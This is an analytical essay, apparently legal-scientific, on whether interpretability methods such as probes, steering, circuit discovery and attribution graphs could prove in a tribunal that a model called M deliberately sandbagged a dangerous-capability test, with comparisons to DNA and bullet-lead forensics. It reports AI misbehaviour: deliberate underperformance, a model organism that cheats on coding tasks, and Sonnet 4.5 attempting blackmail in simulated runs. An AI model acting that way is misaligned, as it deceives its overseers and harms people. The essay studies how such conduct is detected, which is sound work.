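Suppose the regulator's analysts push M along the suspected direction and its score on ordinary questions falls from 80% to 30%. The push may simply have damaged the model, as almost any sufficiently large push would. The analysts therefore need to repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size. In $n$ dimensions, the overlap (cosine) between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction contains almost nothing of the suspected one. If random pushes also lower the score to about 30%, the analysts have learned only that a push of that size damages M.

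A model's later layers learned to process the activations that text produces. A large change to those activations can create ones that no text would produce, and the model's behaviour is then weak evidence of how it normally works. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* when they suppressed some directions in the activations of several of Anthropic's Claude models. Suppressing more directions, or suppressing them in later layers, tended to make the models' answers incoherent. The answers of the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, became less coherent before their content changed in any interesting way.

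Analysts should therefore try several strengths, starting with weak ones, and check at each whether M still performs well on unrelated tasks. An effect that appears while M otherwise works normally is much better evidence than one that appears only when M can barely write a sentence.

This problem is unusually serious for sandbagging because damage to a model also makes it fail. An experiment that *raises* M's score would be more convincing. If removing the suspected direction raised M's score on the dangerous-capability test from 20% to 70%, damage would be a poor explanation, and M would evidently have had more ability than its original score reflected. On multiple-choice questions with four options, though, damage could explain a rise from 10% to 25%, since a model answering at random would get about 25%.

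Even the rise to 70% would not prove that M had failed deliberately. The direction might represent the caution that safety training attaches to dangerous subjects, in which case removing it would have stopped a kind of refusal. Analysts could check this by removing the same direction and testing M on harmless questions that it is willing to attempt and on requests that it openly refuses. If M began to comply with the requests it had refused, caution would be the better explanation.

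### A strong recent case

Gurnee and colleagues offer some of the best causal evidence so far about a model's unspoken reasoning. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would alter the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get one direction for each word at each layer. They then read an activation by listing the words whose directions it matches best.

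The researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the model's middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

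This is convincing because the researchers predicted a particular new answer. A damaged model would give wrong answers, but there would be no reason for them to match the number of legs on an ant. The researchers also considered whether the "spider" direction might already contain some of "8". If so, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the numbers directly. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the answer.

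In another experiment, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part that the word directions could account for and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. They asked the model to think of, say, a sport, then swapped one part or the other for that of a different sport, keeping the changes equal in size. Swapping the first part brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

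Their test with Spanish passages is the most relevant to M. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Yet the lens had found "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks. The researchers used only eight passages, but the contrast was sharp. A concept can therefore be present in a model's activations even when the behaviour in question does not depend on it. Even if an analyst correctly found "fail" in M's activations during the dangerous-capability test, she would need an intervention to show that it contributed to the low score.

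Random directions may also be too easy a comparison. The paper reports that, in the middle layers, parts of the network amplified the word directions roughly ten times as strongly as random ones. A push towards "banana" might therefore disturb M more than a random push of the same size. If the regulator's suspected direction resembles a word direction, it could have a larger effect than the random directions even if it has nothing to do with sandbagging. The analysts should also test directions for unrelated concepts.

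In a broader test across 16 kinds of question, swapping items such as countries or months gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists. They also found that well-practised behaviour can bypass these representations, so they do not claim that monitoring them would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

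The labels are open to question too. The researchers applied the lens to a model organism that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked highly, while a baseline model showed essentially none. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as deceptive intent. But the signal was already substantial in an earlier version of the model, which had trained on documents describing such cheating but not yet on the coding practice that taught it to cheat. The words might therefore partly reflect the content of those documents. M's training data probably also included text about sandbagging, so "sandbag" in its activations would be weak evidence of a plan.

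The controls also vary from one experiment to the next. When the researchers removed 28 directions linked to recognising a test, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 simulated runs, up from none, but the main text reports no random-direction control for that result. Outside checks have only begun. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reproduces a small example on one of them in its article *J-Space*, but repeating the Claude experiments would require Anthropic's weights.

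### Testing the instrument first

A broken measurement in interpretability usually gives a plausible number instead of an error message. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six cases from one research programme on how models refuse requests and represent morality. Each looked like a finding until a check revealed the fault.

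Reblitz-Richardson asked whether the direction for refusing a request in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, lies among its directions for moral content. The test measures how much of a direction lies within the moral set, from 0 to 1. Reblitz-Richardson first tried it on moral directions left out of the set one at a time, which should have scored high. At the position just before the model's reply, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. The test did not separate moral directions from random ones at that position, so a low score for refusal would not have shown that refusal lies outside the moral set.

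The activations at that position turned out to vary in very few ways. The participation ratio estimates the effective number of dimensions from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the main axes of variation:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The space had effectively 14.7 dimensions and the moral set had three, so a typical direction would overlap with the moral set by about $\sqrt{3/14.7} \approx 0.45$ by chance.

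M's developer would need the same kind of check before claiming that M contains no sandbagging direction. The developer would have to show that its method finds a direction that M certainly contains, such as the one for instructed failure, at the same layer and position.

Even a comparison with random directions can fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single number in each activation accounted for 59% of the variance, so random directions drawn to match this variation nearly all pointed the same way. The 95th percentile of their scores on a similar test was 0.92 out of a possible 1, which almost nothing could have beaten. Reblitz-Richardson corrects this by rescaling each number by its own spread before running the test.

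Two of the other faults could easily occur in M's case. If a score is already at its maximum or minimum, an intervention cannot push it further, and the small changes that remain can go in either direction. Measuring too late in the network can also mislead, because a layer after the answer is fixed may reflect the decision without having influenced it. Reblitz-Richardson used four open models, demonstrated each fault on only one or two of them, and left replication by other groups to future work.

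### Are controls enough?

Interpretability researchers have a good reply to much of this. They found these illusions by using controls, and an expert can run the same controls on M. An analyst with M's weights can make as many randomised copies of the model as she likes, which a neuroscientist cannot do with a patient's brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several useful comparisons need no retraining and at most one run of the model. On this view, a tribunal should distrust a report without controls but has no special reason to distrust interpretability in general.

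The reply works for known illusions, because each control rules out a particular alternative, such as the wording of the texts or damage from a large push. Controls cannot help when several explanations fit all the evidence equally well, which the same paper argues is the deeper problem with many current methods. More examples and narrower error margins would not separate those explanations. Only a new intervention for which they imply different results can do that, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which intervention that is. This is also why competent analysts may find different circuits for the same behaviour.

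An expert who has run every control below could reasonably tell a tribunal that the main known alternatives do not explain the result, but she could not rule out every other explanation.

### Controls for an expert report on M

| Control | What failure would imply |
|---|---|
| Test the probe on questions that mention deliberate failure while M is trying to succeed, and on failures without any instruction in a model organism. | The probe responds to the instruction or the subject. Its reading is not evidence of intent. |
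| Train the same probe on at least 20 copies of M with random weights. | The wording of the texts explains the probe's success in training. |
| Show that the method finds a direction known to exist in M, at the same layer and position. | A failure to find sandbagging means nothing. This would hurt the developer most. |
| Repeat the steering with random directions of the same size. | The size of the push explains the effect. |
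| Repeat it with directions for unrelated concepts, also of the same size. | M is sensitive to directions of this kind, and the label "sandbagging" has no support. |
| Try several strengths, and measure M's performance on unrelated tasks at each. | If the effect appears only when M performs badly at everything, the analysts have damaged it. |
| Compare the altered activations with those from ordinary runs, and change their parts separately. | The intervention may use a pathway that M never uses by itself. |
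| Remove the direction during the disputed test and see whether M's score rises. | The direction can cause failure, but nothing shows that it did so in the test. A backup pathway could also explain the lack of change. |
| List every layer, feature, direction and strength that the analysts tried. | Chance may have produced the reported result, and nobody can calculate how likely that is. |

A failed control weakens the side that relies on the result, but it does not prove the other side's case. If a control is missing, the problem is easier to deal with because a tribunal could order the analysts to run it. Most of these controls need only M's weights, the original texts and some computing time.

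## Would two competent analysts find the same circuit?

Suppose the regulator's expert traces M's low score to a circuit, and her result passes every control. The developer's expert, working just as carefully on the same weights, might still find a different circuit. Finding a circuit takes a series of decisions, and researchers have published several reasonable ways to make each one.

### How researchers find a circuit

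*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher treats the model as components joined by connections. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks that process each word's activations separately. About 32,500 connections link these components to each other and to the model's input and output.

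She then picks a behaviour. In a standard task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". She also writes a corrupted version, for instance with a third name in place of the second "John", so that the text no longer shows who received the drink. She runs both versions and records the activations. Next she repeats the original run, but makes one connection $e$ carry what it carried in the corrupted run, and scores the connection by the change in the output:

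$$S(e) = Y(\text{original run with } e \text{ corrupted}) - Y(\text{original run}).$$

Here $Y$ might be how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". If the change is tiny, she drops the connection. The remaining connections are the circuit. To check it, she corrupts everything outside the circuit and sees whether the model still answers "Mary". Then she corrupts only the circuit and sees whether the model fails.

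Exact scoring is slow because it takes two runs per connection for every text, or about 65,000 runs for a single sentence in GPT-2 small, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025). Researchers therefore usually estimate the scores from gradients. Even the exact scores varied a lot from one text to another, with a standard deviation often about half the mean, and the estimates varied more. A connection near the cut-off can easily fall on either side of it. When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly redrew their texts from the same dataset, the resulting circuits had an average pairwise overlap of 56%, measured as the connections in both circuits divided by all the connections in either.

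Researchers also run the final check differently. Some keep only the connections on their list, while others keep every outgoing connection of any component on it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second, looser method raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of their systems' "general logic". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two analysts with the same model and software would file the same statement if they chose different reasonable settings. Mahale took every setting from a published implementation, fixed the plan before the main run, and applied it to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small.

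The table lists the seven choices. Its last column gives the share of pairs of analyses that would still produce different statements if everyone made that one choice the same way.

| Choice | Options | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure whether the behaviour survives | 4 | 59.4% |
| What to put in place of a removed connection's signal | 7 | 70.1% |
| Which output quantity to use when scoring connections | 6 | 70.2% |
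| How much of the behaviour the circuit must preserve | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to corrupt the text | 4 | 70.9% |
| Which wording of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the seven replacement signals don't use a corrupted text, so there are 22 combinations of signal and corruption. Multiplying these by the other options gives

$$22 \times 6 \times 2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 15{,}840$$

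complete sets of choices, which Mahale calls specifications. The software crashed on a seventh way of scoring connections, and Mahale left that one out instead of repairing it. In 8,279 specifications no circuit met the required standard, so 7,561 produced a statement.

A fixed program converted each circuit into one of nine statements, which described where in the network most of the circuit lay and whether it involved few or many components. Two random specifications gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, placed the behaviour in many components in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, placed it in few components in the late layers.

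Much of the conflict between these two statements comes from the size of the circuits. Mahale says that the statements contradict each other, and a regulator would read them that way because they point to opposite ends of the network. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all produced the same statement. Mahale's counts imply that it was the early-layer one, with these large circuits accounting for 2,692 of its 3,107 cases. The late-layer statement came mostly from circuits with 10 or 20 connections. An analyst who keeps ten connections may be describing the last step of a process whose earlier steps appear only in a larger circuit. If so, each statement could be true of the part it describes.

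To remove this effect, Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and shortened each statement to just the part of the network. The statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs, an average that includes the largest circuits, whose statements never differed. With the fuller statement, 34% to 58% of pairs differed at each circuit size between 10 and 2,000 connections.

### When could a regulator accept the statement?

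Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether such a statement is stable enough to file. If $\pi^*$ is the most common statement's share of the specifications and $\alpha$ is the tolerance for disagreement, the evidence passes when

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement had to account for at least 80% of the 7,561 specifications, or 6,049. It accounted for 3,107 (41%), so it failed, and it would have passed only at a tolerance of about 59% or more. A much vaguer statement with two possible versions, intended for people affected by an automated decision, also failed, at 72.9%.

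Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, but a worthless statement can pass. When Mahale drew random sets of 1,000 or more connections, the sets touched every component in the model and always produced the same statement, so they would have scored 100%. A tribunal that used this rule should therefore also ask how often random circuits of the same size produce the winning statement.

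When size was held fixed, Mahale's circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs overall, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so they carry some information about the model.

One author did this work on one small model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m, another small model, was planned but not yet run when the paper appeared. Over half of the specifications produced no circuit, and about half of those that did used the same measure, out of four, of whether the behaviour survives. Mahale gives every specification equal weight, whereas real experts probably favour a few popular settings and would agree more often than 73.2% suggests. For M, the study is a good reason to demand a stability test, though it is too limited to predict the result reliably.

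### Several explanations that all pass

Better data and better estimates would remove some of this disagreement, but not the part that comes from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations meet every criterion the field uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively.

Researchers studied a small neural network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and accepting either. The researchers tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these had, on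 average, about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps that fitted its activations. They also started from two candidate procedures and looked for each in the network. Both fitted perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on the intermediate steps.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. A language model does a huge number of things at once, so it may be more constrained than these toy networks, but nobody can list all the circuits in a large model to check.

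Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. That standard is sensible for an engineer, and it would suit a tribunal deciding only whether disabling certain components makes M safe to release. It doesn't suit the rule against sandbagging, because "M recognised the test and suppressed the answer" and "M didn't know the answer" lead to opposite findings. The regulator therefore has to do more than show that its own explanation fits.

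### Different circuits, same computation?

Bayat Makou and colleagues give the best reason to think that disagreement between circuits is less serious than it looks. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single task, copying a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and varied how common the words were. Two circuits from words of similar frequency overlapped by 79% in the smallest model and 38% in the largest, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

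Despite these differences, the circuits did nearly the same job. When the researchers added the connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range to the connections shared by all ranges, accuracy on other ranges improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that range. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The same method did detect a real difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. They conclude that a difference in structure isn't enough to show a difference in mechanism.

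If this were true of Mahale's circuits, a high rate of disagreement would mean only that analysts had drawn the same mechanism in different ways. Mahale tested this by comparing which examples each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong, on 60.3% of examples. Circuits with the same accuracy that made unrelated mistakes would have agreed almost as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

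$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.603 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.015.$$

Identical behaviour would give 1. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This answers the objection only in part. A third of Mahale's circuits had just ten connections, and circuits of that size got about 51% of examples right. If being right means preferring the correct one of two names, these circuits were close to guessing, so disagreement between them is unsurprising. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly compared circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's largest circuits, which got about 95% right, agreed on 92% of examples and always produced the same statement, though kappa stayed low because their few mistakes fell on different examples. For circuits with between 500 and 2,000 connections, the statements disagreed more than the circuits' answers did, as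 we would expect if the objection were right.

In M's case, each expert could run the other's circuit on her own test questions. If both circuits predicted M's answers equally well on both sets of questions, the tribunal could treat the two diagrams as versions of one finding, but it would still have to decide whether that finding showed sandbagging.

### Larger models

Circuits seem to become less stable as models grow. In their work on variance, Méloux and colleagues found circuits less consistent in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small. In a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions, one reasonable combination of settings produced a circuit that overlapped only 9% with the median circuit.

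Some of the instability comes from the method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a better way to score connections and tested it on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. With the new scoring, circuits found from different samples of the same kind of text overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. But they found that a model can use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for matching a verb to its subject fell into two groups with almost no overlap. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models, the circuits for the Mary-and-John task also changed with the structure of the prompt. Two experts who phrase M's test questions differently might therefore find different circuits and both be right about the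 questions they used.

Researchers who study larger models often use attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* explains the method, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable network trained to imitate them and traces how that network's features lead to the output. The imitation is imperfect, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the modified model matches the original exactly on a given prompt only because added "error" terms make up for whatever the readable network misses. An exact match is therefore not evidence that the graph is complete.

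Attribution graphs also add decisions, because someone has to train the readable network, and a second training run may learn different features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, built graphs from sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. A graph transferred from one to another lost much of its content, mostly at features that had just missed the cut-off for being counted as active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is slightly more encouraging. Many of the features in such graphs were single neurons of the original model, and these were more likely than the other features to reappear after retraining.

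The analyst then has to trim the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the 7,500 most influential features and *CodeCircuit* (2026) keeps up to 8,192, both partly to save memory. An expert would have trouble explaining to a judge why the 8,000th feature counts in one analysis and not in the other, even though neither limit is wrong.

Two experts could each defend a different version of a graph by choosing different measures of success. In a study of small models, Li corrected the standard graph to allow for features switching on and off. When Li removed one feature, the median error in predicting the other features was 0.74 with the standard graph and 0.12 with the corrected one. On a grammar task, though, the corrected graph predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the standard graph.

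Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Because they collaborated, their work doesn't show what teams working independently would find. None of the comparisons above involved a model close to the size of today's leading systems, which M would presumably resemble.

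### Four remedies

A fixed protocol is the most obvious remedy. If a regulator prescribed every setting, two analysts would get the same circuit apart from software errors and chance. But they would agree because they had followed the same instructions, which might be bad. Prescribing only one setting does little, since even with Mahale's most influential choice fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. A protocol for M would need to be validated on models whose mechanism is already known, such as the small ones that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to use two rules.

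An analyst can also register her analysis in advance by submitting a dated plan before she sees any results. M's regulator could file its settings with the tribunal before it received the weights. This would prevent the regulator from trying fifty specifications and reporting the most damaging one, much as a rule about retesting would have helped in *Semrau*. But it wouldn't settle which specification is right, because the developer could just as honestly register a different plan and reach the opposite conclusion.

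Reporting results for the whole range of specifications deals with that problem, because the tribunal can see how much the answer depends on the settings. In their variance study, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 redrawn datasets. But an expert can still skew the results by choosing which specifications to include. Suppose she runs ten specifications and four support her client. If she adds twenty minor variations of those four, her client's share rises from 40% to 80% (24 of 30) and passes Mahale's test at a 20% tolerance. The parties, or an expert chosen by the tribunal, should therefore settle the list of specifications before anyone runs the analyses.

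In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call on the field to build a permanent system for checking its own claims. They start with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly correct and that differences in method had prevented a direct comparison. A court that relied on peer review would have accepted either paper.

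Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticisms, which researchers now scatter across forums and private messages. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. For M, a tribunal could learn from such a record that the regulator's method had failed in two replications, or that it rested on an assumption researchers had since disproved. Lan and colleagues offer only early examples of guidelines, and they warn against adopting or trusting an audit system before people have tested it in practice. They also don't want the guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct, although a busy court would be tempted to use them that way.

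## Can a field that changes its methods every year meet a general-acceptance test?

California judges apply the general-acceptance test from *Frye*, so they would have to find out which interpretability methods the relevant scientists accept. The answer depends partly on the year. In 2024, an expert could have called sparse autoencoders the leading method with little disagreement. By the end of 2025, a prominent team that had worked on them had turned to other research.

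### Who has to accept what

*Clemons v. State* (Battaglia, 2006) shows how much a general-acceptance test depends on which scientists a court asks and what it asks them about. Police had taken cartridges from a car in which Gemar Clemons was a passenger. An FBI chemist testified that the trace elements in some of them matched those in bullets from a murder victim's body so closely that they had probably come from the same pot of lead. The trial judge allowed the testimony, noting that the chemist had done tens of thousands of these analyses.

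Maryland's highest court reversed the conviction. It treated analytical chemists and metallurgists as the relevant community, a much wider group than the FBI's own examiners. Nobody disputed that the laboratory could measure antimony or copper in a bullet, but scientists disagreed about whether a match showed a common source, so the court held that part of the testimony inadmissible.

Interpretability researchers are the obvious community for M, but the field is small. A judge who asked only people who build probes would be close to asking only the FBI's examiners about bullet-lead analysis. Machine-learning scientists in general know how easily a classifier learns an irrelevant pattern, though many have never trained a probe. Statisticians can object to counting every flagged answer as separate evidence without knowing anything about language models.

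All three groups would probably accept the principle that activations carry information about what a model is processing. They would probably also accept the technique of fitting a weighted sum to activations, which is ordinary statistics. But the regulator wants to use the score as evidence that M failed deliberately without being told to, and the published tests give none of these groups good reason to accept that use.

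The choice of community matters more with circuits. An interpretability researcher might accept circuit analysis as a useful technique that needs care. A statistician who read that two reasonable analyses of GPT-2 small gave different statements 73% of the time might reject the technique. Nobody appears to have surveyed these groups on the question, so a judge would have to infer their views from what they publish.

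Maryland's courts later explicitly addressed the gap between a technique and its use. In *Eddie Lee Savage, Jr. v. State of Maryland*, Greene required a neuropsychologist to provide an "analytical bridge" from the accepted science to his conclusions in the case.

### From sparse autoencoders to the methods of 2026

In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic research on them. That year Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, called sparse autoencoders an effective way to discover interpretable features.

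In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, published a comparison of sparse autoencoders with ordinary linear probes for recognising harmful intent in users' prompts. The test included jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training) that had not appeared in the training data. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect. A probe limited to one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

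The team also trained an ordinary probe on activations that the sparse autoencoder had reconstructed. This probe did worse on the new jailbreaks too, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

Smith and colleagues didn't treat their own result as decisive, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Smith's group stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool, having found them useful for tasks such as spotting accidental patterns in a dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

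Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in the same month. The replacement network they use is closely related to the sparse autoencoder, and Smith and colleagues had said they doubted related methods as well. One leading laboratory was therefore cutting back on a family of methods while another was building a major new tool from it.

In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his DeepMind team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models and now preferred work it could check on today's models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, then tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The Jacobian lens and FAR.AI's larger deception probes also date from 2026.

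Linear probes are older than any of these methods and had a better reputation after the 2025 comparison, which helps M's regulator a little. But nobody can label deliberate failure by reading M's answers the way a person can label harmful intent by reading the prompt.

### What researchers regard as unsettled

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists problems the field has yet to solve. Its 29 authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and other organisations. They include Josh Batson and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, and other researchers have often tested Goldowsky-Dill's method for building deception probes. According to one heading, current methods for breaking a network into parts, which include sparse autoencoders, "lack solid theoretical foundations". According to another, probes "detect correlations, rather than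 causal variables".

M's developer would quote both headings in court. The regulator could reply that any review of open problems will list many of them, and that one about cancer research would be just as long. That is a fair response to the claim that the whole field is unreliable, but it doesn't address the point about probes, which comes from people with every reason to want their methods believed.

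### Two forensic precedents

DNA profiling had a bad start in court. According to BioWorld, the geneticist Eric Lander complained in 1989 that laboratories had to meet higher standards to diagnose strep throat than to put a defendant on death row. *Lessons from the "DNA War"*, a law review article, describes courts that excluded DNA evidence because scientists did not generally accept it as reliable.

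Much of the argument was about how rare a matching profile is. Suppose a profile has five independent markers, and one person in ten has each of them. The share of people with the whole profile is

$$\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

If each marker is twice as common in the suspect's ethnic group, the share of that group with all five markers is $(1/5)^5$, or 1 in 3,125. In 1992 a committee of the National Research Council recommended a calculation that deliberately favoured the defendant, whatever his ancestry. Critics called it arbitrary and said it ignored population genetics, as the council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) recounts. In April 1993 the director of the FBI asked for another study.

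Lander and his former opponent Bruce Budowle, an FBI scientist, declared the dispute "laid to rest" in October 1994, before that study was finished. The National Academies announced the study's results in 1996. The committee confirmed that the science was valid and recommended new formulas for the chance that matching samples came from different people.

Bullet-lead analysis, which the FBI used from the late 1960s, attracted much less attention. In 1970 the researchers who developed it warned that two bullets could match on all three elements they could usually measure without coming from the same lot. The FBI's examiners nevertheless told juries that matching bullets probably shared a source. Between the early 1980s and 2004 they examined bullets in about 2,500 cases, and prosecutors used the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them, according to the FBI (2007).

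The Maryland court reviewed earlier decisions that had admitted this evidence and found that none had examined it under *Frye* or *Daubert*. In some of those cases the defence had not challenged the method. A defence lawyer later claimed that the scientific community for bullet lead had "consisted of two people in the FBI". He was arguing a case and may have exaggerated, but the FBI's laboratory was the only one in America doing the analysis, so few outsiders had reason to test it. Publication alone didn't expose the problem either, since the FBI was still citing about 50 publications in support of the method in February 2004.

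William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist, helped expose the flaws in the FBI's bullet-lead analysis. He and his colleagues obtained production data from a lead refiner and published their analysis in 2002. Within a single pour of lead, the copper content could vary by 142% and the tin by 1,871%. Refiners had also shipped indistinguishable batches over many years. The National Academies' *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found the chemical technique sound but raised concerns about how the FBI interpreted the results. In 2005 the FBI permanently abandoned the method, mainly because nobody could say how much a match meant.

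Both methods used good instruments, and the disputes were about what a match meant. The assumptions behind DNA profiling turned out to be mostly true, and researchers could measure how accurate they were.

| Assumption | DNA profile | Bullet lead | M's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample represents its source. | A person's blood and skin normally carry the same DNA. | Lead from one pour can vary widely. | A high score must mean the same on questions about weapons as on the ordinary questions used in training. |
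| Different sources look different. | Population data show roughly how often unrelated people share a profile. | Bullets made months apart can match, and nobody knew how often. | Inability, refusal and caution must rarely produce the score that deliberate failure produces. |

DNA profiling also had determined opponents within a few years of reaching the courts. Interpretability has such critics too, and they publish quickly and can repeat much of the work on open models. The regulator's reading of M has the same weakness as bullet-lead analysis, since nobody yet knows how often a compliant model would give the same result. But the regulator could estimate that rate on M itself.

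### Does constant revision count against a method?

M's developer could argue that general acceptance takes time because other laboratories have to try a method, find its faults and agree on its limits. If researchers move on after a year or two, they never reach that agreement, and what looks like acceptance may be fashion. Smith and colleagues themselves speculated that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders.

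The regulator could answer that scientists find their mistakes by revising their methods. Committees recommended two different ways of calculating how rare a DNA profile is within four years, and the revision strengthened the method. But bullet-lead examiners drew much the same inference for over thirty years, largely because so few people checked it.

The regulator could add that the basic principles of interpretability have stayed the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. But they also argue that the field depends on what they call a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. So the settled principles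 cover how researchers can examine a network, but not whether they can understand what it has learned.

I find the regulator's general point persuasive, but it isn't enough to support the reading on M. Why researchers dropped a method matters more than how quickly the field changes. Forensic laboratories replaced the DNA techniques of the early 1990s with faster ones, which gave no reason to doubt the earlier matches. Bullet-lead analysis ended because the inference was unsound. Sparse autoencoders fall between these two cases. Their past results aren't false just because a simpler tool performed better, but they recovered 9% of the true features in a test, which is a reason to re-examine those results.

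### Three rules, applied to M

A court or regulator could require acceptance of basic principles only. Scientists agree that activations carry information and that a classifier can find patterns in them, so the reading on M would pass. A probe that detected only the length of M's answers would also pass, as would bullet-lead analysis, because its chemistry was sound. Also requiring an analytical bridge would exclude these cases, but the decision would then depend almost entirely on the bridge. The wording of the principle matters too. If the court required acceptance of Explanatory Optimism, it might have to exclude every circuit, including the good ones.

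Another possibility is to approve a named version of a method for a fixed period. A Maryland statute makes DNA evidence automatically admissible if it meets certain standards. In *Phillips v. State*, the trial judge decided that the evidence did not qualify under the statute, but admitted it after a general-acceptance hearing. An AI regulator could approve, for example, a linear probe on one layer with published training texts and a fixed rule for setting the threshold. Both sides would then know the settings in advance and could not choose them to suit their case.

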